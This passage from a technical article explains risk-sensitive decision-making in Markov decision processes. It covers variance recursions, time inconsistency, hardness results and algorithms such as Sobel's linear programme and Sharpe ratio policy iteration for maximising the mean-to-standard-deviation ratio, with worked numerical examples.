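The variance is M(s) − J(s)², and dividing J(s) by the square root of the variance gives the ratio if the rewards are excess returns. Sobel's own version also lets the reward depend on the next state and covers third and higher powers of the total in the same way. For the undiscounted case, *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) recommends working with J and M rather than the variance, because the equations for J and M are linear and the equation for the variance is not.

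One of Sobel's examples has three states and a discount factor of 0.5. State 1 gives a reward of 10 in every period forever, for a discounted total of 20. State 2 gives 1.5 in every period forever, for a discounted total of 3. In state 3 the decision maker can settle or wait. Settling gives 1.5 now and leads to state 2. Waiting gives nothing now and has a 20% chance of leading to state 1 and an 80% chance of staying in state 3.

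Settling gives a sure 3. For a policy of always waiting, two recursions cover every possible waiting time. The mean satisfies J = 0.5 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × J), so J = 3.33. The mean square satisfies M = 0.25 × (0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × M), so M = 25. The variance is 25 − 11.11 = 13.89, and the ratio is 3.33 / √13.89 = 0.89.

The variance of the return also has a recursion, which follows from the law of total variance. It equals γ² times the average variance at the next state, plus a one-step variance, which is the variance of the expected return across next states. *From Dirichlet to Rubin* (2022), a study of exploration in learning algorithms, uses the undiscounted form. In that form, when the state and action determine the reward, the variance of a run's total reward equals the expected sum of the one-step variances along the run.

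### Why the formulas cannot improve a policy

One can find the policy with the highest mean return by improving it state by state, because monotonicity guarantees that a better continuation never lowers the mean from an earlier state. Sobel showed that this guarantee does not hold for the variance.

His counterexample again uses a discount factor of 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 1 in every period forever, which is worth 2, and state 1 gives no reward. From state 1, the decision maker can stay, move to state 2 for certain, or gamble, which leads to state 2 with probability a and otherwise back to state 1. State 1 has a certain value of 1 if the continuation is "move" and 0 if it is "stay", so both continuations have zero variance.

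Now suppose the decision maker gambles once before following either continuation. If the continuation is "move", the gamble leads to a value of 1 or 2, and the variance of the discounted total is a(1 − a)/4. If it is "stay", the gamble leads to a value of 0 or 2, and the variance is a(1 − a), four times as large. The two continuations have equal variance, but the variances one step earlier differ because the continuations have different means.

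Sobel had in mind an algorithm that would maximise the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation by improving one state at a time. He wrote that one could still run the calculations, but that the example casts doubt on whether they would ever stop and, if they did, whether the policy would be the best one. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) notes that repeating the recursion for the square, by contrast, brings any initial guess closer to the right answer. An algorithm can therefore estimate M from sample runs and subtract J² afterwards.

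That helps with evaluation, but it does not settle which action to take, because M and J have to trade off against each other and the terms of the trade depend on the past. If the decision maker has already earned w, the expected square of the final total is

w² + 2wJ + M

In the two-stage example, A has J = 1 and M = 1.25, while B has J = 3 and M = 13. Choosing B instead of A always raises the expected total by 2, but it raises the expected square of the total by 11.75 after a first reward of 0 and by 27.75 after a first reward of 4. A fixed weighting of J and M, applied to stage 2 alone, therefore cannot rank B higher in one case and A higher in the other.

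### Abandoning the best plan

Another weakness of the plan with the ratio of 2.26 is that the decision maker will not want to carry it out. If stage 1 pays 0, the plan is to choose B, but a decision maker who recalculates the ratio at that point gets 2 for A and 1.5 for B, and switches to A. If stage 1 pays 4, the possible totals are 4.5 or 5.5 with A and 5 or 9 with B. The ratios are 10 and 3.5, so the decision maker keeps to A as planned. Someone who re-optimises at stage 2 therefore always chooses A, and gets an overall ratio of 1.46.

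This is time inconsistency, which also affects the trading strategy that reaches the highest ratio at a fixed date. The reason for choosing B after a 0 was to bring the poor branch closer to the good one. Once the 0 has happened, the good branch is no longer possible and drops out of the calculation, so that reason no longer applies.

A precommitted policy is the plan that looks best at the start, followed whatever happens. An equilibrium policy is one the decision maker never wants to leave, given the choices they will make at later stages. Here the precommitted policy has a ratio of 2.26 and the equilibrium policy, always A, has 1.46. Adding the reward so far to the state lets a backward method find the precommitted policy, but it doesn't remove the temptation to leave it, because a decision maker who switches to A after a 0 in stage 1 already knows that reward.

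The better policy depends on who is judging. If the two stages make up one year of a fund's life and the fund is judged on its yearly totals over many years, a manager who sticks to the plan will show a ratio near 2.26, and one who re-optimises will show 1.46. An investor who goes through the two stages only once has less reason to care about the branch that did not happen.

But in this example both of them sometimes choose A, which is hard to defend because B dominates it. B's lower and higher payoffs are each above A's, so anyone who prefers more money should always choose B. The ratio-maximiser takes A after a 4 because an unusually good total lowers the ratio, as with investment Y in the single-period case.

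With several stages, the decision maker can even do better by choosing to lose money. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2013), in *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes*, point out that someone who has done unexpectedly well early on "may actively seek to incur losses" later to keep the variance down. Suppose stage 1 pays 0 or 8 instead of 0 or 4, and stage 2 also offers a sure loss of 3. The best plan is now to choose B after a 0 and the loss after an 8, which gives totals of 1, 5, 5 and 5 and a ratio of 2.31. Choosing A after the 8 would give a ratio of 1.80.

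They concede that behaviour like this makes the approach debatable in fund management, but defend it for engineering, with the example of a process that deposits material on a surface. The manufacturer wants to deposit a large amount on average but also wants the components to be alike, so an unusually thick layer is a defect. Holding back after a good start is reasonable in that case.

### Memory and coin tosses

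In an ordinary MDP, some policy based only on the current state and time does as well as any other. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that this is false when the goal is to maximize the mean total reward under a cap on its variance. In one of their examples, the variance must be zero, and the decision maker can either stop and earn 0 or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose a further reward of 0 or 1. A policy based only on state and time cannot respond to the gamble's result, so it has to stop. A policy that uses the result can take the further 1 only when the gamble paid 0, so its total is always 1.

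Randomising between actions can also help. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed 0.5. Without randomising, only the first action is allowed. Choosing the second with probability 0.25 gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.44, within the limit. A decision maker who can randomise and see the reward so far gains nothing from knowing the rest of the history.

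Randomising helps because of the cap, but it never raises the highest achievable ratio. In the example just given, the risky action has a ratio of 1 and the randomised policy has 0.38. The ratio increases with J / √M, and tossing a coin between two plans averages their values of J and of M. The square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots, so J / √M for the randomised plan cannot exceed the higher of the two original values. To maximise the ratio, it is therefore enough to consider rules that fix one action for each combination of time, state and reward so far.

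### How hard the problem is

An agent that remembers its reward so far can follow the best plan, but finding that plan can take a very long time. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy achieves a mean of at least one given number with a variance of at most another.

Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, the partition problem, which asks whether one can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, the process begins with a coin toss. On heads it ends at once with a total of 0, and on tails it passes through five states, one for each number. In the first state the decision maker chooses a reward of +5 or −5, in the next +4 or −4, and so on.

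The variance of the total is zero only if the total on tails is also 0, so the positive terms must cancel the negative ones. Choosing +5, −4, +3, −2 and −2 does this, because 5 + 3 = 4 + 2 + 2. Any method that can determine whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore solve the partition problem. With 50 numbers, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose the signs.

The argument also applies to the ratio if every run starts with a sure reward of 1 and ends with a toss that pays +0.1 or −0.1. If the numbers can be split evenly, the total can average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ratio is 10. If they cannot, the sum on tails is at least 1 away from 0 and the ratio stays below 3. Deciding whether a policy can reach a ratio of 10 is therefore at least as hard as the partition problem.

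The partition problem is hard only when the numbers are large. If they are small whole numbers, the running total can take few values, and a computer can track them all. The exact method of Mannor and Tsitsiklis relies on this, so its running time depends on the size of the rewards as well as the number of states.

Policies that see only the state and the time cannot use this workaround, and for them the problem stays hard even if every reward is +1, −1 or 0. The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which each of several variables must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "x₂ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₅ is true".

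The process first picks a clause at random, or ends at once with a total of 0. The decision maker then picks one of the clause's three conditions and earns +1 if that condition requires its variable to be true and −1 if it requires false. The process moves to a state that belongs to that variable, where the decision maker chooses a second reward of +1 or −1. Since the process can end at once with 0, the variance is zero only if the second reward always cancels the first. A decision maker who remembers the first reward can always do this. One who sees only the variable's state must choose the same reward whichever clause came before, which amounts to declaring the variable true or false. A zero-variance policy that ignores the past therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Such a policy is simpler to write down than one that uses the past, but harder to find.

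Hardness results concern the worst case, and many practical problems may be easier. Still, according to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), researchers had no efficient method for problems involving the mean and variance of rewards accumulated over a fixed number of steps, even though such problems arise in portfolio selection and inventory management.

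### What a recursion can evaluate

Sobel's recursions work because the values of J and M at the next states are enough to compute both at the current state. Other quantities, such as the median, lack this property. Suppose a process moves to state 1 with probability 0.6 and to state 2 with probability 0.4, and state 2 always pays 3. If state 1 always pays 1, the median reward from the start is 1. If state 1 instead pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, its median is still 1, but the median from the start is 3.

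Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics Bellman closed if a recursion can compute the whole set from the rewards and the same statistics at the next state. They considered finite sets in which each statistic is the average of some function of the total reward. They proved that, with discounting, the only closed sets of this kind are those equivalent to the averages of the first n powers of the total reward, for some n. For example, the mean and the average square together form a closed set.

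In the proof, the recursion must express the average of h(r + γG) through the averages it already keeps, for every reward r. Every shift of h must therefore be a combination of a fixed, finite list of functions. By a theorem from 1970, only products of powers and exponentials have this property. Discounting also multiplies the function's argument by γ at each step, which turns exp(λx) into exp(γλx), a new function that is not on the list. This leaves only the powers, though the exponentials also stay on the list when there is no discounting.

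*Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) extends the classification to statistics that are not averages. A closed set can include the largest and smallest possible totals, but it can never include quantiles such as the median, whatever other statistics it contains.

The Sharpe ratio meets this condition, since it needs only the first two powers. This matters in practice because algorithms that approximate the whole distribution of the total can get its spread wrong. In a test by Rowland and colleagues on a chain of states, one standard method overestimated the variance because it rounded each possible total to a fixed grid. A naive version of another method underestimated the variance so badly that its distribution soon shrank to a single point. The first error would make the ratio too low, and the second would make it far too high.

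### What a recursion can optimise

A recursion that evaluates a fixed policy can carry several numbers at once, but optimisation needs a single criterion for choosing an action at each state. As the first section explained, without discounting, only the mean, the exponential utility and criteria equivalent to them pass both tests of Marthe and colleagues.

The test about mixing gambles is the central axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so any continuous criterion that passes it must rank gambles by the average of some utility function u. To also pass the test about adding a sure amount, the criterion must lead to the same choices however much has already been earned. This requires u(x + c) = a(c)u(x) + b(c), which only linear and exponential functions satisfy.

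The result holds even if the method stores the full distribution of later rewards at every state instead of a few statistics. In the two-stage example, such a method would have the full reward distributions of A and B and would still choose A by its ratio, both after a 0 and after a 4. The right choice also depends on the reward so far and on the other branch, and the distribution of later rewards includes neither.

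A method can avoid the theorem's limits by changing the state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that adding the reward accumulated so far to the state makes it possible to solve backward for any utility function of the total reward. The ratio is not an expected utility, so it needs a further step, described in the section on totals at a fixed date.

### Exponential utility as a substitute

Exponential utility avoids the need for extra state because exp(λ(r + G)) equals exp(λr) × exp(λG). The reward already earned multiplies every option's score by the same amount and so cannot change their order. Ronald Howard and James Matheson used this in 1972 to write a Bellman recursion for risk-averse decisions without discounting. If the rewards are fixed by the state and action, it reads

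Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(λVₜ₊₁(s′)) }

This recursion differs from the ordinary one only in how it averages over next states. When λ is negative, poor next states get more weight than their probabilities. The plan is also time-consistent, so the decision maker never wants to abandon it.

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards and of the risk they carry, so the decision maker behaves as if λ shrank by the factor γ at each step. Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 how to solve the problem with this changing λ. The best policy then depends on the time step as well as the state, even if the process itself never changes.

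To see how the exponential utility relates to the variance, write λ = −b and expand it in powers of b:

mean − (b/2) × variance + (b²/6) × third central moment − …

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures skew. If the total is normally distributed, every term after the variance is zero, so the match is exact, as in the single-period case. Otherwise the two are close when b times the standard deviation of the total is small. Mannor and Tsitsiklis remark that the difficulty of the mean-variance problem is some reason to use exponential utility instead.

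The approximation can break down quickly as b grows. With b = 0.1, the plan "always B" from the two-stage example has an exponential utility of 4.603 and a mean-variance score of 4.600. With b = 1, the figures are 2.35 and 1.00. A score of 1.00 makes little sense, because 1 is the plan's worst possible total and occurs only a quarter of the time. With b = 1, the best plan also differs between the two criteria. The plan that takes B after a 0 and A after a 4 ranks highest on mean-variance, with a score of 2.44, but its exponential utility is 2.33, slightly below that of "always B".

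The exponential utility has two drawbacks that the ratio does not. Someone has to choose b, and the resulting decision depends on the size of the stakes, since doubling every reward has the same effect on it as doubling b. These drawbacks mattered little in the single-period case with normal returns, because an investor who could adjust the stake ranked funds by the ratio whatever the value of b, but in an MDP with fixed rewards there may be no stake to adjust.

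Solving the exponential problem for many values of b and keeping the policy with the highest ratio does not recover the best ratio either. B dominates A, so an exponential decision maker chooses B after a 0 and after a 4 for every b. The search therefore ends with a ratio of 1.77 and misses the plan with a ratio of 2.26. That is a loss only if the decision maker really wants the ratio, since the missed plan has an average total of 4 and the chosen plan averages 5.

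## Maximising the ratio of long-run rewards, from 1985

Sobel showed in *Maximal mean/standard deviation ratio in an undiscounted MDP* (1985) that a linear programme can find the policy with the highest per-period ratio. A decision maker maximising this ratio does not have to remember the reward so far, as they would when maximising the ratio for a total, because the per-period ratio depends only on single-step rewards and not on how they add up along a run.

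### Frequencies instead of histories

Suppose a policy has run for a very long time, and let x(s, a) be the fraction of steps at which the process is in state s and the decision maker takes action a. Then

mean = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

mean square = Σ r(s, a)² x(s, a)

and the variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. This is the steady-state variance, which Ma and colleagues trace to Filar, Kallenberg and Lee's *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (1989).

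The frequencies must satisfy a balance condition, because the process enters each state as often as it leaves it:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′

The frequencies x(s, a) must also add up to 1, and none can be negative. All these conditions are linear in the frequencies, as are the mean and the mean square. According to *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013), Manne used the same conditions in 1960 to find the policy with the highest average reward by linear programming. The policy that corresponds to a set of frequencies chooses a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. With discounting, the balance condition gains a term for the starting state, but everything remains linear.

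This is simplest when the MDP is unichain, meaning that every policy that fixes one action per state settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. In other MDPs the frequencies can depend on where the process starts, and the linear programme needs a second set of variables. Kallenberg notes that checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-complete in general, although the answer is obvious in many models, for example when any state can follow any other.

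In a unichain MDP, policies that look only at the current state can produce any frequencies that policies using the whole history can. White (1988) surveys such results in *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes* and explains why the variance has to be that of single-step rewards. Under a policy that depends only on the current state, the reward per step averaged over an endless run has zero variance, because chance variations average out. Rewards still vary from one step to the next, which may matter to the decision maker.

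*Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Kawai and Katoh, 1987) includes a maintenance problem that shows what the steady-state variance measures. A machine is new, slightly worn, badly worn or failed. Replacing it takes one period and costs 10 before failure or 13 after. The reward is 13 minus the period's cost, so it is 13 in an ordinary period, 3 when the machine is replaced early and 0 when it is replaced after failing.

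Waiting for the machine to fail gives a reward of 13 in six periods out of seven and 0 in the seventh, so the mean is 11.14 and the variance is 20.7. Replacing the machine when it is badly worn gives 13 in four periods out of five and 3 in the fifth, so the mean is 11 and the variance is 16. Early replacement has the higher ratio of mean to standard deviation, 2.75 against 2.45.

Kawai and Katoh maximised the mean under a cap on the variance, and proved that the best policy mixes at most two policies that each fix one action per state. With a cap of 18, the best mixture gives waiting a weight of 0.42 and has a mean of 11.06. *A note on maximal mean/standard deviation ratio in an undiscounted MDP* (1989) showed that maximising the ratio never requires such a mixture, because some policy without randomisation is always optimal.

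### Sobel's linear programme

Sobel's programme has the same variables as the one for average reward and one more constraint. To see how one constraint can be enough, fix the mean at some positive value m. The ratio is then highest when the mean square is lowest, so the task is to minimise Σ r(s, a)² x(s, a) subject to the usual conditions and

Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) = m

This is a linear programme. Solving it for each attainable mean m gives the lowest possible mean square, q(m), and the best ratio is the largest value of m / √(q(m) − m²). Because q(m) consists of straight segments, standard methods can trace how the solution changes with m without solving again from scratch for each value. The corners between segments correspond to policies that fix one action per state.

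Ma and colleagues give an example with three states and three actions. The rewards for a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 5, 9 and 7 in state 1; 5, 2 and 0 in state 2; and 2, 4 and 2 in state 3. Every action leads to each state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, so the process visits all three states often under any policy. There are 27 policies that fix one action per state.

| Actions in states 1, 2, 3 | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
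|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂, a₁, a₂ | 9, 5, 4 | 6.17 | 2.19 | 2.81 |
| a₃, a₁, a₂ | 7, 5, 4 | 5.36 | 1.23 | 4.37 |
| a₁, a₁, a₂ | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 0.47 | **9.90** |

The policies differ only in state 1. The first has the highest mean of all 27 policies, and the last has the highest ratio. If m is fixed at 5, a blend of the second and third policies has the lowest mean square. Its ratio is 5.10, which is higher than the second policy's but far lower than the third's. A blend never has a higher ratio than the better of its two parts, for the same reason that a coin toss never raises the highest achievable ratio of a total.

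An analyst who traces the whole range of the mean m with Sobel's method will find the best policy, at least in the unichain case, because that policy must have some mean. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as guaranteeing only a local optimum. According to Sobel's abstract, the same programme is sufficient for other MDPs if the decision maker can choose the starting state.

### One family of ordinary problems

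Several neighbouring problems also depend only on the mean and the mean square. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee subtracted a penalty for the variability of rewards, for both average and discounted rewards, and wrote the result as a nonlinear programme over the frequencies. With the steady-state variance as the penalty, the objective is

mean − c × (mean square − mean²)

The squared mean makes this a convex function of the frequencies. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible set, so here too the decision maker doesn't need to randomise. White points out a drawback of this convexity. Suppose one policy always pays 0 and another has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. With c equal to 1, both score 0, but an equal mixture of them scores −0.25. This violates an axiom of expected utility theory about mixing gambles.

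Huang and Kallenberg, in *On Finding Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Chains* (1994), brought three problems into one mathematical programme: the highest ratio, the lowest variance with bounds on the mean, and the mean with a variance penalty. All three prefer a lower mean square when the mean is fixed, so all three have their solutions on the curve q(m). Huang and Kallenberg trace this curve by solving a series of linear problems that depend on one parameter, θ. In terms of rewards, each linear problem is to find the policy with the highest long-run average of

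θ × r(s, a) − r(s, a)²

This is an ordinary MDP with an altered reward, so a Bellman recursion can solve it. In the three-state example, setting θ to 20 gives the policy with a mean of 6.17, setting it to 14 gives the one with a mean of 5.36, and setting it to 10 gives the one with a ratio of 9.90. An analyst can therefore find the best ratio by solving this MDP for a range of θ and comparing the ratios of the resulting policies.

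The remaining question is how to reach the right θ without sweeping through all of them.

### Dinkelbach's transform

Werner Dinkelbach published a general method for maximising ratios in 1967. Let f(x) / g(x) be the ratio for option x, with g(x) always positive, and let κ* be the highest value of the ratio. Then f(x) − κ*g(x) is zero for options whose ratio is κ* and negative for all others. Maximising this difference, which is not a fraction, therefore gives the same options as maximising the ratio.

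Nobody knows κ* in advance, so the method starts with any option x₀ and its ratio κ = f(x₀) / g(x₀), and then repeats two steps:

1. Find the option x₁ that maximises f(x) − κg(x).
2. Replace κ with f(x₁) / g(x₁).

Each round raises the ratio unless κ is already the highest possible. For the current option, f − κg is zero by the definition of κ, so the maximum of f − κg over all options is at least zero. If κ is below κ*, the value of f − κg at the best option x* is g(x*)(κ* − κ), which is positive, so the maximum is positive too. The new option x₁ then has f(x₁) greater than κg(x₁), and dividing by g(x₁) shows that its ratio is above κ. If the maximum is zero, no option has a ratio above κ, and the search can stop. With a finite number of options the search must end, because the ratio rises every round and so no option can come up twice.

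The freelancer from the previous section can start with the short job, which gives £11.82 an hour overall. At a charge of £11.82 an hour, the plan with the short job scores 0 and the plan with the long job scores £300 − 20 × £11.82 = £63.60. The freelancer switches to the long job, which raises the charge to £15 an hour. Neither plan scores above 0 at that charge, so the search ends.

The method also speeds up as it approaches the answer. Ma and colleagues show that each round multiplies the remaining gap, κ* − κ, by no more than 1 − g(x*) / g(x₁). If the best option is unique, this factor shrinks towards zero as the denominators converge.

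For a portfolio chosen once, an investor can apply the transform directly to the Sharpe ratio. The textbook section *Maximum Sharpe Ratio Portfolio* maximises the mean excess return minus a constant times the standard deviation, and updates the constant after each round. Each round is a convex problem, because splitting money between two funds never gives a standard deviation above the weighted average of theirs, and standard software solves it reliably. In an MDP, each round would still be a hard problem, because randomising between two policies adds the variance between their means and can push the standard deviation above that average.

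### From the ratio to an ordinary MDP

Ma and colleagues solve the problem in three steps. First they square the ratio, which removes the square root. Since the squared mean equals the mean square minus the variance,

ratio² + 1 = mean square / variance

The right-hand side is a fraction with a numerator that is linear in the frequencies. Call its value κ. Dinkelbach's transform then gives what they call the mean-squared-variance problem, which is to maximise

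mean square − κ × variance

The variance is still an obstacle because it measures distances from the policy's mean, which changes with the policy. A Bellman recursion requires each action's reward to be independent of the rest of the policy.

The second step replaces the true mean with a fixed guess, y, which they call the pseudo mean. The average squared distance from y equals the variance plus (mean − y)², so it is never less than the variance, and the two are equal when y is the true mean. With y fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP with the reshaped reward

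r(s, a)² − κ (r(s, a) − y)²

Suppose κ = 8.89 and y = 4.5 in state 1 of the example. Action a₁ has reward 5 and reshaped reward 25 − 8.89 × 0.25 = 22.8. Action a₂ has reward 9 and reshaped reward 81 − 8.89 × 20.25 = −99, because 9 is so far from 4.5 that the penalty exceeds the squared reward.

The third step is to find the right y, and the 2025 method does this with a global search developed by Xia and Ma (2023). One could instead solve the MDP, set y to the mean of the resulting policy and repeat until nothing changes. Xia (2020) developed a policy iteration of this type for the long-run mean and variance, but in general it reaches only a local optimum.

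Suppose policy d is best for the reshaped reward with guess y, and let d′ be any policy whose mean is at least as close to y. On the reshaped reward, each policy scores its true mean-squared-variance score minus κ(mean − y)². Policy d scores at least as high as d′ despite a deduction at least as large, so its true score must also be at least as high. Solving one ordinary MDP therefore shows that no policy with a mean in an interval centred on y has a higher true score than d. The algorithm then picks a new y in the middle of a range it has not yet covered, and repeats until it has covered every mean between the lowest and highest possible rewards.

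Their algorithm, Sharpe ratio policy iteration, therefore has three nested loops:

1. The outer loop updates κ by Dinkelbach's transform.
2. The middle loop tries values of y until the intervals cover the whole range.
3. The inner loop solves the ordinary MDP for the current κ and y, by policy iteration.

### The algorithm at work

In the three-state example, the outer loop starts with κ = 0, so the reshaped reward is the squared reward. The best policy is then (a₂, a₁, a₂), which has a mean of 6.17 and a ratio of 2.81. Its κ is 2.81² + 1 = 8.89.

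With κ = 8.89, the middle loop begins at y = 4.5, halfway between the lowest reward, 0, and the highest, 9. The best policy for this guess is (a₁, a₁, a₂), whose mean of 4.67 differs from the guess by 0.17, so the solution rules out only the policies with means between 4.33 and 4.67. The next guess is 6.83, halfway between 4.67 and 9. It gives (a₃, a₁, a₂) and rules out means from 5.36 to 8.31. After seven guesses, the ruled-out intervals cover everything from 0 to 9, and (a₁, a₁, a₂) has the highest score. Its κ is 99, which corresponds to the ratio of 9.90.

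The outer loop then repeats all seven guesses with κ = 99. No policy scores above zero, so none has a higher ratio. The algorithm solves 17 ordinary MDPs in total, more than half the number of policies, so evaluating every policy would be as easy in a problem of this size.

Ma and colleagues also propose a second version, SRPI+, with two shortcuts. As soon as it finds a policy with a higher κ, it switches to that κ without finishing the middle loop. It also uses any positive score, v, to rule out all policies with means between −√(v/κ) and √(v/κ). SRPI+ needs nine MDPs for the example, seven of them in the last round, where neither shortcut can help because no better policy exists.

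For larger problems, they generated 30 random MDPs of each size, with equal numbers of states and actions, and recorded the average number of ordinary MDPs each version solved.

| States (and actions) | First version | SRPI+ | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 13 | 1,540 |
| 10 | 144 | 93 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 30 | 900 | 406 | 8 × 10⁸⁸ |
| 50 | 2,114 | 950 | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| 100 | 7,008 | 3,140 | 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ |

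The counts are tiny compared with the bound, which allows for a search that visits every policy. Going from 10 states to 100 multiplies the first version's count by 49, which is faster than the almost linear growth that Ma and colleagues describe. The growth is closer to linear in the number of state-action pairs, which rises a hundredfold. Larger MDPs also take longer to solve, so the total work grows faster than the counts in the table. Random problems may also be easier than real ones.

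### What is new in the method

Ma and colleagues say that theirs is, as far as they know, the first dynamic programming method to find the best Sharpe ratio in an MDP with a guarantee. The claim covers less than it may seem to. For κ above 1, expanding the square in the reshaped reward gives

(κ − 1) × [θ r(s, a) − r(s, a)²] − κy², with θ = 2κy / (κ − 1)

Multiplying rewards by a positive constant or subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy. Every MDP that the algorithm solves with κ above 1 therefore belongs to the one-parameter family in Huang and Kallenberg's programme, so the search over κ and y is a search over θ alone. Kawai and Katoh had also solved problems in this family by policy improvement in 1987. Sobel's *Mean-Variance Tradeoffs in an Undiscounted MDP* (1994) notes that policy improvement can compute all the best combinations of high mean and low variance, which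 include the policy with the highest ratio.

Ma and colleagues add a rule for updating the parameters and a proof that the search ends at the best policy. They also argue that methods based on mathematical programming usually need many more variables and don't scale to large problems. But Sobel's programme needs no extra variables, and their experiments don't include it, so the experiments don't show which approach is faster. Their better argument is that most algorithms that learn from sample runs are based on dynamic programming, and these algorithms are needed when the transition probabilities are unknown.

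Another route comes from Zadorojniy, Osogami and Davidovich (2023), in *A Rigorous Risk-aware Linear Approach to Extended Markov Ratio Decision Processes*. They maximise the expected reward divided by a power, between 0 and 1, of an expected risk, where each state and action has its own reward and risk. If the risk is the squared reward and the power is one half, the objective is

mean / √(mean square)

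which equals S / √(1 + S²) for a policy with Sharpe ratio S. This rises with S, so the best policy is the same. Their algorithm starts with the policy that has the least risk. It then changes the action in one state at a time, always choosing the change that adds the most reward per unit of added risk, and finally picks the policy with the best ratio among those it has visited.

They prove that this method finds the optimum if all expected rewards and risks are positive and two technical conditions hold. They can guarantee a short running time only if the actions can be ordered so that a larger action, such as investing more money, always means more risk. With n states and k actions, the running time then grows no faster than n⁴k². The prospects for solving this problem efficiently are still better than for the version with totals, which Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved NP-hard.

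### Three assumptions about the rewards

Ma and colleagues need three assumptions. First, the rewards must already be excess rewards, measured from the highest mean that any policy can achieve with zero variance. If no policy has zero variance, as in the example, the benchmark is zero. Second, any policy with zero variance, whose ratio would be undefined, is given an artificially large variance so that the method doesn't choose it. Third, the best ratio must be positive and larger in absolute value than any negative ratio. Otherwise, squaring could make the algorithm choose a policy that reliably loses money, because −3 and 3 have the same square.

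The first assumption matters more in an MDP than in finance, where the riskless rate is a natural benchmark. If the decision maker in the example could earn 4.5 per step elsewhere, each reward would be 4.5 lower relative to that alternative. The ratio of (a₁, a₁, a₂) would fall from 9.90 to 0.35 and that of (a₂, a₁, a₂) from 2.81 to 0.76, which reverses their order. An engineer who maximises the ratio for output or cost savings has to choose a zero point, and that choice can change the best policy.

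### Is the highest ratio worth having?

The usual argument for the Sharpe ratio is that an investor can borrow to scale up a safe fund until it is as risky as a riskier one. If the rewards in the example came from such funds, the investor could hold (a₁, a₁, a₂) 4.7 times over. That would have the same standard deviation as (a₂, a₁, a₂), 2.19, but a mean of 21.7 instead of 6.17. The argument doesn't automatically apply to an MDP, because its states and actions fix the rewards. A factory, for example, can't borrow to get 4.7 copies of a steady production line. The argument does apply to a trading strategy if the trader can multiply all the positions without moving prices.

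Without scaling, the policy with the highest ratio in the example is hard to defend as a way to earn money. Both it and the policy (a₂, a₁, a₂) pay at least 4 at every step, but (a₂, a₁, a₂) pays at least 5 in 70% of steps, against 67% for the other, and pays 9 in 37% of steps, which the other never does. The single-step rewards of (a₂, a₁, a₂) are therefore better by first-order stochastic dominance. Its ratio is lower because the ratio penalises its good outcomes, as it did those of investment Y in the single-period case.

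The steadier policy also does not make a low long-run total less likely. After 100 steps, it would have earned about 467 on average, while the other policy would have earned about 617 with a standard deviation below 25, so the steadier policy would almost never be ahead.

The mean-variance objective can also favour the steadier policy, but only if the decision maker dislikes variance enough. The best policy is (a₂, a₁, a₂) when the constant c is below 0.24, (a₃, a₁, a₂) when it is between 0.24 and 0.54, and (a₁, a₁, a₂) when it is above 0.54. The ratio has no such constant, so it selects the steadiest policy even for someone who cares little about variance.

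The per-period ratio is easier to justify when fluctuations are harmful in themselves. Xia applied his mean-variance method to an energy storage system that smooths the output of wind power, where a sudden surplus can be a problem as well as a shortfall. Even then, someone has to decide how much average output to give up for a steadier supply, and the ratio fixes that trade-off regardless of their preference.

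## Maximising the ratio of a total at a fixed date, from 1989

Maximising the ratio of a total requires a policy that depends on the reward so far, unlike maximising the per-period ratio, as Ma and colleagues do. The backward method works on expected values, so it cannot maximise the ratio of a total directly, but it can minimise the expected squared distance between the total and a target.

### From a ratio to a target

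Let G be a plan's total excess reward, with mean m and variance v, and let q = v + m² be its mean square. For any positive target c,

E[(1 − G/c)²] = 1 − 2m/c + q/c²

This is the average squared distance of the total from c, as a fraction of c². If m is positive, it is smallest when

c = q/m = m + v/m

and it then equals 1 − m²/q, which is v/(v + m²). Dividing top and bottom by v gives 1/(1 + S²), where S is the plan's ratio, m/√v. Therefore

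1/(1 + S²) = min over c of E[(1 − G/c)²]

A higher ratio makes the left side smaller, so the plan with the highest ratio has the lowest score over all plans and all targets. In particular, no other plan scores lower when c is fixed at this plan's own target. With c fixed, dividing by c² does not affect the ranking, so this plan also minimises E[(G − c)²].

The target is always above the plan's mean, by 25% if the ratio is 2 and by 100% if the ratio is 1. The decision maker therefore has a reason to raise the mean as well as reduce the spread.

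Nobody knows the best target in advance, so the search starts with any plan that has a positive mean and repeats two steps:

1. Compute c = m + v/m for the current plan.
2. Find the plan with the lowest E[(G − c)²], and make it the current plan.

Step 1 finds the target c that minimises E[(1 − G/c)²] for the current plan, and step 2 finds the plan that minimises it for that target. Neither step can raise this value, so the ratio never falls. The mean also stays positive, because the value starts below 1 and any plan with a mean of zero or less gives a value of at least 1.

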